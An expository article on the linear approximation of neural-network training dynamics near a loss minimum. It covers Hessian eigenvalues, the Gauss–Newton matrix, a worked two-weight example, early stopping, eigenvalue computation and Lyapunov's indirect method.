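# Linearising a deep network's training dynamics around a minimum, and when the approximation holds

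## Gradient descent as a dynamical system, and what linearising it means

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights, and training sets them. Most training uses some variant of gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps that reduce the network's error on a set of examples. Gradient descent is a dynamical system, meaning a rule that takes the current state (here, the weights) and returns the next one. Mathematicians often study such a system near a point of rest by replacing the rule with its best linear approximation there, because linear systems, unlike most nonlinear ones, can be solved exactly. In deep learning the points of rest that matter most are the minima of the training loss, and the linear approximation comes from the loss's second derivatives.

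### The training rule

A network is a function f(w, x), where x is an input and w is the vector of all the weights. Training varies w while the examples stay fixed, whereas using the finished network varies x while w stays fixed. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues, 2026) calls training the dynamics of the network and using it the dynamics on the network.

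Given N training examples, each an input xᵢ with its correct answer yᵢ, the training loss is the average error:

L(w) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(f(w, xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ measures how far an output lies from the correct answer. A common choice is half the squared distance. Since the examples do not change, L depends on the weights alone, and one can picture it as a landscape over the space of weights, with height standing for error. The gradient ∇L(w), the vector of first derivatives, points in the direction of steepest ascent, and gradient descent steps the opposite way:

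w → w − η∇L(w)

The number η is the step size, or learning rate. This version of gradient descent uses every training example at every step. Practical training usually uses a small random batch instead, which adds noise.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) observe in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers can write down the "equations of motion" of training and record every weight along the way. But the equations are hard to analyse because they are nonlinear, coupled and high-dimensional.

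An equilibrium is a weight setting that gradient descent leaves unchanged because the gradient there is zero. Every minimum of the loss is an equilibrium, and so is every saddle point, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. An interpolating minimum is one where the network fits all the training examples exactly, and modern networks often have enough weights to reach one.

### Discrete steps and gradient flow

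As the step size η shrinks, gradient descent approaches gradient flow, the differential equation dw/dt = −∇L(w), with n steps corresponding to time t = nη. Theorists like gradient flow because calculus applies to it directly, but real training takes finite steps.

Elkabetz and Cohen (2021), in *Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*, bound how far gradient descent can drift from gradient flow. Gradient descent is Euler's method, the simplest numerical scheme for solving a differential equation, applied to gradient flow, so the known error bounds for Euler's method apply. If the loss curves upward in every direction by at least some fixed amount, a single small step size keeps gradient descent within a chosen distance of the flow for all time. If some directions have no curvature but none curve downward, the step size that guarantees that distance up to time t shrinks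 as 1/t. Where the loss curves downward, it can shrink exponentially with t. Elkabetz and Cohen argue that networks with simple activations, started near zero, mostly avoid this worst case, and in their experiments on small networks a smaller step often changed the path only slightly.

Gradient descent and gradient flow can behave differently even for a single weight on a parabola. Take the loss ½λ(w − w*)², with curvature λ > 0 and minimum w*. Under gradient flow, the distance to w* decays smoothly for any λ. Under gradient descent with learning rate η, each step multiplies the displacement by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ is below 1, the weight approaches w* from one side. If ηλ is between 1 and 2, the weight overshoots at every step but still converges. Above 2, it overshoots by more each time and diverges. Vastola (2026), in *On the stability of learning*, finds the same three regimes in a model of a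 synapse that receives its learning signal only occasionally, with the inverse of the signal's arrival rate in place of η.

In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) describe networks whose largest curvature climbs during training until it reaches 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Gradient descent then keeps oscillating without diverging. Gradient flow is a poor model of that phase, and *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) states that it cannot capture the oscillations. A linear approximation meant to describe actual training should therefore start from the discrete update rule and keep η in it.

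### The linear approximation

Let w* be a minimum and let δ = w − w* be the displacement from it. A Taylor expansion of the gradient around w* gives

∇L(w* + δ) = ∇L(w*) + Hδ + terms of second and higher order in δ

The first term on the right vanishes because w* is an equilibrium. H is the Hessian, the square matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the second derivative of L with respect to the weights wᵢ and wⱼ. Putting the expansion into the training rule and discarding the higher-order terms leaves

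δ → (I − ηH)δ

where I is the identity matrix. This is the linearised dynamics. It keeps the curvature of the loss at w* and drops every change in that curvature from one place to another, which is the information that third and higher derivatives carry.

The Hessian H is symmetric, so weight space has a full set of perpendicular directions v, called eigenvectors, along which H only stretches or shrinks: Hv = λv. The eigenvalue λ is the curvature of the loss along v. At a minimum no eigenvalue is negative, and the largest is called the sharpness. Along each eigenvector the linear system reduces to the one-weight parabola above, with that eigenvector's λ, which makes the system solvable.

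The same linearised dynamics can be derived in other ways. *Zeroth-Order Optimization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) defines them as the training rule applied to the quadratic approximation of the loss, L(w*) + ½δᵀHδ. At an interpolating minimum with squared error, one can also keep the loss unchanged and linearise the network's outputs in the weights around w*. *The alignment property of SGD noise* (2022) points out that training this linear model reproduces the linearised dynamics exactly.

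A better-known linearisation in deep learning theory expands the network around its initial weights. Simon and colleagues explain that, under suitable scaling, a very wide network stays close to that linear model throughout training, but its internal features never change. Expanding around the minimum requires no special width and allows the features to have changed earlier in training, but it describes only the part of training near the minimum.

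### A network with two weights

Training can be nonlinear in the weights even when the network's output is linear in its input. A deep linear network, for example, only multiplies its input by several weight matrices in succession, so a single matrix could compute the same function. Yet Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) note in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* that its training follows coupled equations with products of up to three weights.

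The smallest case has two weights a and b and the output abx. Train it on one example, with input 1 and correct answer 1. The loss is

L(a,b) = ½(ab − 1)²

and the rule of gradient descent becomes

a → a − ηb(ab − 1)
b → b − ηa(ab − 1)

The update for a contains the cubic term ab² when multiplied out. A network with a single weight c and the output cx would have the update c → c − η(c − 1), which is already linear. Both networks compute the same functions, the straight lines through the origin, and differ only in how the weights enter. Saxe and colleagues show that the two-weight dynamics also arise in larger linear networks with one hidden layer. When the inputs are uncorrelated and the starting weights are suitably aligned, such a network splits into independent pairs (a, b). Each pair obeys the gradient-flow version of the two-weight equations, with the target 1 replaced by the strength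 of one correlation between inputs and outputs.

Every pair with ab = 1 is an interpolating minimum. In the (a, b) plane, these pairs form a hyperbola with two branches. One branch passes through (½, 2), (1, 1) and (2, ½) and approaches the positive axes without touching them. The other is its reflection through the origin and passes through (−1, −1). The loss is zero along both branches, which form the floors of two curved valleys. Between them, at the origin, is a saddle where the loss is ½. From there, the loss decreases toward both valleys and increases along the line a = −b.

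The starting point and the step size both affect which point of the hyperbola training reaches. Saxe and colleagues show that gradient flow conserves a² − b². From (2, 0), where this quantity is 4, the flow therefore ends at about (2.06, 0.49). Gradient descent does not conserve it, because its steps are discrete. *Product-Stability* (Gan, 2026) studies general losses of the product of two weights, and its formulas imply that each step in this example multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²(ab − 1)². With η = 0.1, the first step from (2, 0) lowers the quantity from 4 to 3.96. Gradient descent therefore ends at a slightly more balanced minimum than the flow does.

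At (1, 1) all four entries of the Hessian equal 1. Its eigenvalues are 2, along the direction (1, −1)'s perpendicular (1, 1), which crosses the valley, and 0, along (1, −1), which follows the valley floor. The formula for scalar networks of any depth in *Gradient Descent Monotonically Decreases the Sharpness of Gradient Flow Solutions* (2023) gives the same matrix. Elsewhere on the hyperbola the nonzero eigenvalue is a² + b², which grows without limit toward the ends and is about 100 at (10, 0.1). Each minimum therefore has its own linear system, and the nonzero eigenvalue is smallest at (1, 1) and (−1, −1).

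The example also shows exactly what linearising discards. Write a = 1 + p and b = 1 + q. The derivative of the loss with respect to a is then

(p + q) + (2pq + q² + pq²)

The linear system keeps the first bracket and drops the second. At p = q = 0.01 the true derivative is 0.0203 and the linear value is 0.02, which is about 1.5 percent too low. At p = q = 0.1 the true derivative is 0.231 and the linear value is 0.2, which is 13 percent too low. At p = 0.1 and q = −0.1, on the tangent to the valley floor, the linear value is zero but the true derivative is −0.009, so gradient descent moves the weights even though the linear system predicts no change.

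The mismatch is larger far from the minimum. Suppose gradient flow starts at a = b = 0.1, where the output is 0.01. In Saxe and colleagues' exact solution, the output reaches one half at time 2.3, because the weights first have to leave the neighbourhood of the saddle, where the gradient is weak. In the linear system at (1, 1), the output reaches one half at time 0.56 from the same start. Close to the minimum the two agree again, and the remaining error decays at rate 2, the nonzero eigenvalue.

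### What people want from the linear system

The linear system may approximate the real one well enough for some predictions but not others. How near the minimum the approximation holds, and for how long, may also depend on the prediction. Several lines of work depend on these limits.

The most direct use of the linearisation is to predict convergence speed, since errors shrink faster along directions with larger Hessian eigenvalues. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the corresponding result for networks linearised at their initial weights, where the smallest eigenvalue of a fixed matrix sets the worst-case training speed. Near a minimum, the Hessian's eigenvalues determine the speed in the same way, as long as they stay roughly constant along the training path.

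A second use of linearisation is to decide whether training can settle at a given minimum. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) notes that the full dynamics is intractable in most cases. Many studies therefore test whether the linearised dynamics would stay near the minimum, which requires a sharpness of at most 2/η. Vastola tested such a prediction on a small nonlinear network. He started the network close to a known solution, computed the Hessian there and derived the rate of feedback below which learning should become unstable. Just below that rate, the loss blew up as predicted. But training still looked unstable over the length of the runs at 1.2 and 1.3 times the rate, and became smooth only at about twice the rate. The linear theory partly explains this gap, because it predicts that fluctuations die out more slowly near the threshold,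 though the threshold alone would have been a poor guide to choosing a feedback rate.

Theorists also want to know which of many minima training selects. *Theory of Deep Learning III* (2018) argues that a deep network trained by gradient descent behaves like a linear gradient system near a minimum. It uses this to extend a result from linear models to deep networks, that training picks the solution with the smallest weights. *Theory IIIb* (2018) takes the same approach, linearising around an equilibrium. This conclusion depends more on the approximation than an estimate of training speed does, because it concerns the whole set of minima, while the linear system describes only the area around one.

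Finally, the Hessian can be used to estimate, without retraining, what would happen if the training data changed a little. Removing example i changes the loss slightly, and if the loss is quadratic around w*, the minimum shifts by about (1/N)H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ(w*), where ℓᵢ is the loss on that example. Estimates built on this formula are called influence functions, and researchers use them to trace a model's behaviour back to particular training examples. The formula needs an invertible Hessian at a true minimum. The two-weight network's Hessian has a zero eigenvalue and so no inverse, and Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, note that neural networks usually violate the requirement too. They trained language models with and without sentences that contained a chosen grammatical pattern or fact, then checked whether influence scores picked out those sentences. On average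 the high-scoring examples were relevant, though they did not always contain the pattern or fact itself. Because the scores also rest on crude approximations of the Hessian, these experiments cannot isolate the error due to linearising.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, report that influence estimates match retraining well for linear models but often poorly for neural networks. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) reports that when training continues on the altered loss, the estimates follow the change in the weights only for a limited time, then become less accurate as the real trajectory moves away from them.

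## The linear system at a minimum and what it predicts

Near a minimum w*, the gradient of the loss is approximately Hδ, so the linearised dynamics of gradient flow is the differential equation

dδ/dt = −Hδ

For gradient descent it is the rule derived earlier:

δ → (I − ηH)δ

Both can be solved exactly along the eigenvectors of H.

### The solution along each eigenvector

Let v₁, v₂, … be the perpendicular eigenvectors of H, each of length 1, with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …. Any starting displacement δ₀ is a sum of components along them, δ₀ = Σᵢ cᵢvᵢ. Each component evolves separately, like the single weight on a parabola. Under gradient flow, the displacement after time t is

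δ(t) = Σᵢ cᵢ exp(−λᵢt) vᵢ

and under gradient descent, the displacement after n steps is

δₙ = Σᵢ cᵢ (1 − ηλᵢ)ⁿ vᵢ

The loss above its minimum value is then ½ Σᵢ λᵢcᵢ²(1 − ηλᵢ)²ⁿ.

When ηλ is small, a component shrinks by a factor of e in roughly 1/(ηλ) steps. The linear system converges only if η is below 2/sharpness, so a direction whose curvature is a million times smaller than the sharpness needs at least about 500,000 steps to shrink by a factor of e. Real networks have such a range of curvatures. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) estimated the eigenvalues for a language model with 150 million weights and tracked them over six orders of magnitude. The linear system therefore predicts that the loss drops quickly while the sharp directions settle, then more and more slowly.

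A component with λ = 0 has a multiplier of exactly 1, so training never changes it in the linear system. *Theory of Deep Learning III* derives a test from this, in which random noise is repeatedly added to a trained network's weights and training resumes each time until the loss recovers. Components along curved directions should return to their old values, while those along flat directions should keep the noise and follow a random walk, whose typical distance from the start grows as the square root of the number of disturbances. The experiment used a five-layer network for classifying small images. The noise, added every 100 passes through the data, had a quarter of the standard deviation of each layer's weights. The training loss recovered each time, while the norm of the weights and the loss on new images kept growing. These results fit the prediction only loosely, because noise of this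 size is hardly a small displacement and the network used the cross-entropy loss, whose valley floors slope gently downwards instead of lying level.

The one-step multipliers of gradient flow and gradient descent, exp(−ηλ) and 1 − ηλ, nearly agree for small steps (0.905 and 0.9 at ηλ = 0.1). Above ηλ = 1, only gradient descent overshoots the minimum. Rosca, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On a continuous time model of gradient descent dynamics and instability*, construct a flow that matches gradient descent exactly on a quadratic loss by rescaling the gradient along each eigenvector by −log(1 − ηλ)/(ηλ). When ηλ exceeds 1, the logarithm's argument is negative and the flow takes complex values. A real-valued flow cannot overshoot because it would have to pass through the minimum, where it stops.

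### The Hessian at an interpolating minimum

For squared error, the Hessian has a simple form. Write f(w) for the vector of the network's outputs on all N training examples and y for the vector of correct answers. Divide both by √N, so that the loss is

L(w) = ½‖f(w) − y‖²

The scaling of the loss matters when comparing curvatures with a step size. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) lists the factors that PyTorch applies. PyTorch's mean squared error omits the ½, so for a network with one output its Hessian is twice as large as the one here.

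The Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of f(w), with one row per output and one column per weight. The vector r = f(w) − y is the residual. By the chain rule, ∇L = Jᵀr, and differentiating once more gives

H = JᵀJ + Σₖ rₖ∇²fₖ

The matrix JᵀJ, known as the Gauss–Newton matrix, depends only on how the outputs change to first order. The sum after it multiplies the curvature of each output by the error in that output. At an interpolating minimum every error is zero, so

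H = JᵀJ

exactly, as MacDonald and Vidal (2026), in *Dynamics of Gradient Descent with Large Step Size*, write in setting up their analysis. Since vᵀHv = ‖Jv‖², no curvature is negative, and a direction v is flat exactly when Jv = 0, meaning that a small step along v leaves every training output unchanged to first order. The number of nonzero eigenvalues also cannot exceed the number of rows of J. *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (2017) draws the consequence that with M weights and N examples, at least M − N eigenvalues are zero or, near the minimum, close to it. This count assumes one output per example.

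In the two-weight network with loss ½(ab − 1)², the Jacobian is J = (b, a). The rows of JᵀJ are (b², ab) and (ab, a²), and the residual term adds ab − 1 to both off-diagonal entries. At (1, 1) the residual term is zero, so the Hessian is the matrix of ones given earlier. At the saddle at the origin, J is zero, so all the curvature comes from the residual term. It is −1 along (1, 1) and +1 along (1, −1).

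Training rarely stops exactly at an interpolating minimum, so the size of the residual term matters in practice. *Theoretical characterisation of the Gauss-Newton conditioning in Neural Networks* (2024) notes that this term becomes negligible near convergence. *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018) attributes the few very large Hessian eigenvalues of trained image classifiers to the Gauss–Newton part, and the upper end of the bulk of small eigenvalues on the training data to the residual term. Meterez and colleagues found something similar in a language model that does not fit its data exactly. For the unmodified loss, the largest eigenvalues of the full Hessian and the Gauss–Newton matrix agreed, but the Hessian also had negative eigenvalues, which JᵀJ cannot have. For such a model, the Gauss–Newton matrix approximates the sharpness well but describes the nearly flat directions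 poorly.

### The Jacobian of a multilayer network

Consider a network of m layers. Layer l multiplies its input zₗ₋₁ by a weight matrix Wₗ to get hₗ = Wₗzₗ₋₁, then applies an activation function φ to each entry to get zₗ = φ(hₗ). The network's input is z₀ = x, and its output is hₘ. A small change ΔWₗ in the weights of layer l changes the output, to first order, by

Aₗ ΔWₗ zₗ₋₁

Here Aₗ is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to hₗ. It follows from a recursion that starts at the last layer, with Aₘ = I, and works backwards:

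Aₗ = Aₗ₊₁ Wₗ₊₁ Dₗ

where Dₗ is a diagonal matrix holding the slopes φ′(hₗ). Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, uses the same recursion. If one lists the entries of Wₗ column by column, the block of J that belongs to layer l is

Jₗ = zₗ₋₁ᵀ ⊗ Aₗ

The symbol ⊗ denotes the Kronecker product, which replaces each entry of the left-hand matrix with that entry times the right-hand matrix. *Practical Gauss-Newton Optimisation for Deep Learning* (2017) uses this form. Setting the blocks side by side gives the rows of J for one example, and stacking these rows for all the examples, with the factor 1/√N, gives the whole matrix. In the two-weight network with a as the first layer, z₀ = 1, A₁ = b, z₁ = a and A₂ = 1, which again gives J = (b, a).

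In this formula, the layers jointly determine the curvature. *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* (Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto, 2026) studies linear networks, where every Dₗ is the identity. For two layers and uncorrelated inputs of unit variance, each nonzero eigenvalue of JᵀJ is the sum of a squared singular value of W₁ and a squared singular value of W₂. (Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches vectors in different directions.) The two-weight network, with eigenvalue a² + b², is the smallest case.

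Singh and colleagues contrast this with an earlier analysis that ignored interactions between layers and gave the larger of the two terms instead of their sum. In the two-weight network, dropping the off-diagonal entries turns the Hessian at (1, 1) into the identity matrix, so the sharpness falls from 2 to 1 and the flat direction disappears. The approximation also fails in large models. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) compared the true Hessian of language models with a version that kept only the blocks within layers, and found errors as large as the quantity being approximated.

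### Training the linearised network

The formula H = JᵀJ explains why training the network's linear expansion around w* reproduces the linearised dynamics. The expansion is

f(w*) + J(w − w*)

At an interpolating minimum f(w*) = y, so the residual of this model is Jδ, its loss is ½‖Jδ‖² and its gradient is JᵀJδ, which equals Hδ. Gradient descent on the linear model therefore follows δ → (I − ηH)δ exactly. The model is linear in the weights, but it can be as nonlinear in the input x as the network itself, because the entries of J depend on x through the activations.

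Multiplying the update by J shows what happens to the errors in the outputs:

r → (I − ηJJᵀ)r

The matrix JJᵀ is the tangent kernel. It has one row per training output, whereas H has one row per weight, so for 1,000 examples and a million weights it is far smaller. The layer formula gives its entry for two examples x and x′ in a network with one output:

(1/N) Σₗ (zₗ₋₁(x) · zₗ₋₁(x′)) (Aₗ(x) · Aₗ(x′))

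Each layer adds a term to the tangent kernel entry for two examples. The term is the similarity between the layer's inputs on the two examples, multiplied by the similarity between the output's sensitivities to that layer on the same two examples. If the entry is large, reducing the error on one example also changes the output on the other.

H and the tangent kernel have the same nonzero eigenvalues. If JᵀJv = λv with λ ≠ 0, then multiplying by J gives JJᵀ(Jv) = λ(Jv), and Jv is nonzero because JᵀJv is nonzero. Multiplying by Jᵀ similarly proves the converse. The same curvatures therefore determine how fast the weights and the training errors change. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) adds that this holds only while the kernel stays fixed.

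*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao et al., 2019) solves this system in closed form for networks expanded around their initial weights. The solution also applies to an expansion around w*. This case is simpler if w* is an interpolating minimum, because the residual is then zero and linearising the network gives the same model as taking the quadratic approximation of the loss. The two models differ at the initial weights, where the residual is not zero.

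### Where the linear system ends

If η is below the stability threshold, every curved component decays to zero and every flat component stays, so the linear system ends at

w∞ = w* + P(w₀ − w*)

where w₀ is the start and P is the projection onto the flat directions. When JJᵀ has an inverse, P = I − Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹J. The points where the linear model has zero loss form a flat sheet through w*, and the projection picks the point of that sheet closest to w₀. Gradient descent on the linear model thus reaches zero loss with the least possible displacement from the start. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020) gives the corresponding result for a network expanded around its initial weights, provided that the rows of J are linearly independent.

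The point of the sheet closest to w₀ is not necessarily the one with the smallest norm. The linear system preserves the component of w₀ along the flat directions, so training reaches the smallest-norm point only if that component is zero. Starting at w₀ = 0 meets this condition and is common in linear regression, but in the two-weight network the origin is a saddle point that gradient descent cannot leave.

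### Stopping early

If training by gradient flow stops at time t, the weights have covered a fraction 1 − exp(−λt) of the distance to their end point along an eigenvector with curvature λ. They have nearly converged along sharp directions but barely moved along shallow ones, so early stopping acts as a filter on the eigenvectors. Ridge regularisation, an older statistical method, has almost the same effect. It adds a penalty to the loss, here ½β‖w − w₀‖², which pulls the weights back towards the start. Along each eigenvector, the minimum of the penalised loss lies a fraction λ/(λ + β) of the way from the start to the end point.

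Setting β = 1/t makes the two fractions similar, and they never differ by more than about 0.2. At λt = 0.1 they are 0.095 for early stopping and 0.091 for ridge, at λt = 1 they are 0.63 and 0.50, and at λt = 10 they are almost 1 and 0.91. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) point out in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* that no single β makes them equal for all curvatures. The match becomes exact if each direction has its own penalty. For gradient descent with η below 1/sharpness, n steps give the same weights as a penalty of strength λ/((1 − ηλ)⁻ⁿ − 1) along each eigenvector.

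Ali and colleagues also compared how well gradient flow and ridge regression recover the true coefficients of a linear regression from noisy data. With β = 1/t, the expected squared error of gradient flow is at most 1.69 times that of ridge, at every t and for any inputs. If one tunes each method to its best setting and averages over possible true coefficients, the ratio is between 1 and 1.22. Combining early stopping with a ridge penalty helps only when the penalty is too weak. In an example with 40 data points and 100 coefficients, *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) finds that stopping early improved the result when the penalty was below its best value of about 0.31, but not at or above it.

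These are results about linear regression, so they carry over to a deep network only if the whole path from the start to the minimum stays close to the linear system. In very wide two-layer networks with a single input, the filter corresponds to smoothing. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* shows that the function after t steps approximately solves a problem that balances the fit to the data against the change in the function's curvature since the start of training. The weight on that change falls as 1/t.

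### Computing the curvatures of a large network

Singh and colleagues consider a linear network of m layers that classifies inputs of unit variance and stretches them equally in every layer. At an interpolating minimum, its sharpness (the largest curvature of the loss) is m times α^(1 − 1/m), where α is the share of examples in the most common class. With two layers and 20 percent of examples in that class, the sharpness is 0.89. In experiments, the formula failed on raw image data, whose inputs are correlated, but the trend held with standard random initial weights and a nonlinear activation.

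For real networks, the eigenvalues have to be computed numerically. The image classifier ResNet-50 has about 23 million weights, so its Hessian has more than 500 trillion entries and would fill about two petabytes. But we can multiply H by a fixed vector v without storing H, because Hv is the gradient of ∇L · v. *Hessian Surgery* (2026) reports that this takes two passes of backpropagation and memory of the same order as an ordinary gradient, and that one product on 128 images took about five seconds on an Apple processor.

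Granziol and Juarev instead subtract two gradients:

Hv ≈ (∇L(w + εv) − ∇L(w − εv)) / 2ε

Both gradients come from ordinary training code, which already runs across many machines, so the method could be used to analyse language models with up to 100 billion weights. A large ε adds error from higher derivatives, and a small one magnifies rounding errors. At the best ε, the typical error is around 10⁻⁵ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻² in the 16-bit format common in training.

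The Lanczos algorithm estimates the eigenvalues of the Hessian H from Hessian-vector products. It starts from a random vector q₁ of length 1. At step k it computes Hqₖ, records αₖ = qₖᵀHqₖ, and subtracts from Hqₖ its parts along qₖ and qₖ₋₁. The length of the remainder is βₖ₊₁, and rescaling the remainder to length 1 gives qₖ₊₁. The α's and β's form a small tridiagonal matrix, with the α's on the diagonal and the β's next to it. The eigenvalues of this matrix approximate those of H, and the largest ones become accurate first. For the two-weight network at (1, 1), starting from q₁ = (1, 0) gives α₁ = 1, β₂ = 1, q₂ = (0, 1) and α₂ = 1. All four entries of the small matrix are then 1, so its eigenvalues are 2 and 0, the same as those of H.

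Rounding errors gradually stop the q's from being perpendicular, and the algorithm then returns false duplicates of eigenvalues. Meterez and colleagues saw accuracy fail after about 100 steps at any precision. They therefore stored all 1,200 vectors, about 750 gigabytes spread over 16 graphics processors, and repeatedly corrected them to keep them perpendicular. By their rule of thumb, k steps resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/k² of the largest, so 1,200 steps resolve eigenvalues about 1.4 million times smaller than the largest. Fewer steps take much less computation. *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (2019) reports that 90 steps took an hour on ten graphics processors for a network trained on small images, and 20 hours for a ResNet-18 trained on the much larger ImageNet collection.

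Numerical computation of the Hessian's eigenvalues cannot distinguish a curvature of exactly zero from a very small one, so researchers set a cutoff. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) counts a direction as flat if its eigenvalue is below a chosen fraction of the largest, between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻³ depending on the experiment. The aim is to find directions that barely change the outputs. The upper end of that range is too loose for predicting training, because with η close to 2/sharpness, a component with a curvature of 10⁻³ times the sharpness shrinks by a factor of e in about 500 steps.

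### A worked example

Start the two-weight network at (1.2, 0.9), where its output is 1.08, and expand around the minimum (1, 1). The displacement is δ₀ = (0.2, −0.1), which splits into

(0.05, 0.05) + (0.15, −0.15)

The first part crosses the valley, where the curvature is 2, and the second follows the valley floor, where the curvature is 0. With η = 0.1, each step of gradient descent multiplies the crossing part by 0.8, so after ten steps about a tenth of it remains. The part along the floor does not change. The linear system therefore ends at

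(1, 1) + (0.15, −0.15) = (1.15, 0.85)

The predicted end point, (1.15, 0.85), is the point closest to the start on the line a + b = 2, where the linear model has zero loss. The least-norm point on that line is (1, 1), so the example also shows that the solution nearest the start can differ from the one with the least norm. The true network's output at (1.15, 0.85) is 0.9775, so this point is not quite a minimum of the true loss.

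The true gradient flow conserves a² − b², which is 1.44 − 0.81 = 0.63 at the start. Combining this with ab = 1 gives a² ≈ 1.363, so the flow ends at about (1.168, 0.856). Gradient descent with η = 0.1 ends within 0.0001 of the same point. The linear prediction misses by about 0.019, and starts closer to (1, 1) in the same direction give much smaller errors:

| Start | End of the linear system | End of gradient flow | Distance between the ends |
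|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 0.9) | (1.15, 0.85) | (1.1677, 0.8564) | 0.0188 |
| (1.1, 0.95) | (1.075, 0.925) | (1.0796, 0.9263) | 0.0048 |
| (1.02, 0.99) | (1.015, 0.985) | (1.0152, 0.9850) | 0.0002 |

Halving the displacement cuts the error to about a quarter, and dividing the displacement by ten cuts the error to about a hundredth, so the error is second order in the displacement.

Part of it arises because the valley bends. The linear system ends on the straight line that touches the hyperbola at (1, 1), and at a distance s along that line the hyperbola has moved away by an amount proportional to s². The rest is a drift along the valley. In the linear system a − b stays at 0.3, but under the true flow

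d(a − b)/dt = (ab − 1)(a − b)

Both factors on the right are small near (1, 1), so their product is second order. The output starts too high, at 1.08, so the right-hand side is positive and a − b grows to 0.311 before the output error decays.

The same reasoning applies to any network at an interpolating minimum. The true gradient is J(w)ᵀr, where J(w) is the Jacobian at the current weights. The residual r and the difference between J(w) and the linear system's fixed J are both first order in δ, so the linear system's gradient has a second-order error. Along a flat direction no gradient corrects these errors, so they add up over time, but each new error gets smaller as the residual shrinks. As long as the path stays near the minimum, the total error is roughly ‖δ₀‖² divided by the smallest nonzero eigenvalue, times a constant that depends on how fast J changes. A very small nonzero eigenvalue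 can therefore make the error large even close to the minimum.

Even when the linear system's error in the weights is second order, its predicted loss can be inaccurate late in training. In the example, the curvature across the valley at the true end point is a² + b² ≈ 2.097, but the linear system uses 2. By time 10 the linear system overestimates the remaining output error more than threefold, although the predicted and actual errors are both below a billionth by then.

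The accuracy of the prediction also depends on which point on the hyperbola is chosen as w*. For this start, the flow's own end point is a better choice than (1, 1). Expanding around it predicts an end at (1.1679, 0.8562), which is wrong by only 0.0003. The start is 0.054 from that minimum, compared with 0.22 from (1, 1), and lies almost straight across the valley from it. However, we do not know before training which minimum the flow will reach.

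## What the linearisation theorems guarantee

In the worked example, the error of the linear system shrank with the square of the displacement, but that was one network near one minimum. General theorems compare a nonlinear system with its linear approximation near an equilibrium. Some show only that stability carries over from the linear system to the nonlinear one, while others show that the rates at which trajectories converge carry over too.

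These theorems require every curvature to be nonzero. The minima of the two-weight network fail this condition, and flat directions need different theorems. The examples here therefore use another loss with two weights, called x and y:

L(x,y) = ½x² + 5y² − x²y

It has a strict minimum at the origin, meaning one where every curvature is positive. The curvature is 1 along x and 10 along y. Gradient flow follows

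dx/dt = −x + 2xy
dy/dt = −10y + x²

and the linearised dynamics drops the terms 2xy and x².

### Lyapunov's indirect method

Near an equilibrium, write the dynamics as

dδ/dt = Aδ + R(δ)

where A is the matrix of the linear system, equal to −H for gradient flow. The remainder R(δ) must be of higher order, so that ‖R(δ)‖/‖δ‖ goes to zero as δ does. Lyapunov's indirect method infers stability from the eigenvalues of A. If they all have negative real parts, the nonlinear equilibrium is asymptotically stable, meaning that trajectories that start close enough stay close and converge to it. If any eigenvalue has a positive real part, the equilibrium is unstable. For gradient flow, every strict minimum is therefore stable, and every equilibrium with a direction of negative curvature is unstable.

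The proof in LibreTexts' *Lypanunov's Indirect Method* uses a quadratic function of the displacement that decreases along every trajectory. For gradient flow, the squared distance to the minimum works:

d‖δ‖²/dt ≤ −2(λ_min − ‖R(δ)‖/‖δ‖)‖δ‖²

Here λ_min is the smallest curvature. The distance to the minimum shrinks wherever the remainder R is shorter than λ_min‖δ‖. In the example, λ_min is 1 and R = (2xy, x²), whose length is at most 1.155‖δ‖², so gradient flow converges to the minimum from any start within 0.86 of it. If the remainder is quadratic, this radius is proportional to λ_min, so the theorem may guarantee convergence only from a tiny region when one of the curvatures is tiny.

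For gradient descent, the matrix is I − ηH, and the condition is that every multiplier 1 − ηλ lies strictly between −1 and 1, which means 0 < ηλ < 2. If ρ is the largest absolute value of a multiplier, a displacement δ has length at most ρ‖δ‖ + η‖R(δ)‖ after one step. The distance to the minimum therefore shrinks wherever η‖R(δ)‖ < (1 − ρ)‖δ‖.

Many studies of training stability rely on this result. *Zeroth-Order Optimization at the Edge of Stability* justifies its linear analysis on the grounds that exponential stability of the linearised dynamics implies local stability of the nonlinear dynamics. But the paper counts a linear system as stable if its displacements stay bounded, and it allows zero eigenvalues. With a flat direction, the linear system can be bounded without being exponentially stable, in which case Lyapunov's method does not apply.

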